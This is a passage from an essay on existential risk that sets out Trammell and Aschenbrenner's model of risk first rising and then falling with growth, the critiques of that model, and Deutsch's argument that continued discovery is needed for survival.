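Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect risk to fall. They use δ for the hazard rate, which is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time, and the chance of surviving for ever is then

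*S* = *e*^(−∫δ d*t*).

*S* is above zero only if the total risk, ∫δ d*t*, is finite. If technology stops at a level where δ is above zero, δ stays the same for ever, the total grows without limit, and *S* is 0. They imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924, when δ may have been much lower than it is now. People would go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world kept returning to 1924, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

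In their main model, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people act to reduce the danger. But it also makes people richer, and richer people give up more consumption for safety, because an extra luxury means less to them and they have more to lose. So the risk first rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found that pollution follows it.

In their illustrative simulation, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

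The simulation also suggests that it matters a lot when a society stops discovering. With these numbers, the risk eventually falls by about 0.4 per cent a year, so it halves roughly every 170 years. Suppose it has fallen to 1 in a million a year. If people stop there and keep their safety measures, they will last a million years on average before destroying themselves. If they continue, the chance that they will ever destroy themselves is only about 1 in 4,000 (0.000001 divided by 0.004). Stopping is therefore still fatal eventually, but only after about a hundred times the planet's ten thousand years. Natural catastrophes might well kill everyone before then, unless people had learnt to prevent them.

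The decline isn't guaranteed. According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The later model makes technology the source of danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it withstands the criticism. But it still assumes that governments weigh safety against consumption sensibly, and that safety measures can keep up with new dangers. Even then, a civilisation can survive for ever only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. If it doesn't, faster growth can shorten the civilisation's expected life.

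The model also assumes that the danger comes from having a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. If the danger comes only from developing it (transition risk), stagnation is the safest choice. Bostrom's urn combines the two, since drawing a ball is a gamble and a black ball stays dangerous afterwards. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

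2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on that version, goes too far in concluding from this that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe, and that people can escape risk by speeding up but not by waiting. In the passage it quotes, faster growth increases transition risk if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, so people can go too fast as well as too slowly. The evidence about actual science is no more decisive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about 50%.

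### A society that is already safe

If Deutsch is right that people need new knowledge to survive, they would need vaccines and ways of deflecting comets, but not new kinds of music. A few hundred researchers might be enough, and everyone else could live exactly as before. A well-run vaccine laboratory, like the hobbyist who studied Turing machines, would hardly change the mind of anyone who found the planet of old concerts hollow.

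It is also unclear how much of this work would count as discovery. If a new virus appeared, the planet's doctors might design a vaccine by methods their ancestors had perfected. The vaccine would be new only in the way that tonight's performance of an old quartet is new. Deutsch needs to show that people will keep facing problems that no existing method can solve. They may, but if such a problem arrived, the planet's people could start discovering things again as long as they could still criticise and experiment. They might, however, lose those abilities through lack of practice, or meet a problem that left no time to recover them.

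The survival argument also doesn't support the zero-value claim. If that claim were true, nothing would be lost when a plague or a comet ended a steady-state utopia. Someone who objects to stasis because it will get everyone killed must think a static society has something worth saving, and if she wants people to take risks now for a million safe years later, she must think those years will be worth living.

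In Deutsch's survival argument, discovery is valuable only because it helps people survive. If people had already reduced every danger as far as possible and could keep it there, the argument would give them no reason to keep discovering. Yudkowsky, who thinks novelty is valuable for its own sake, would still want them to continue, but he would have to persuade people who were already safe and happy and likely to remain so for a million years.
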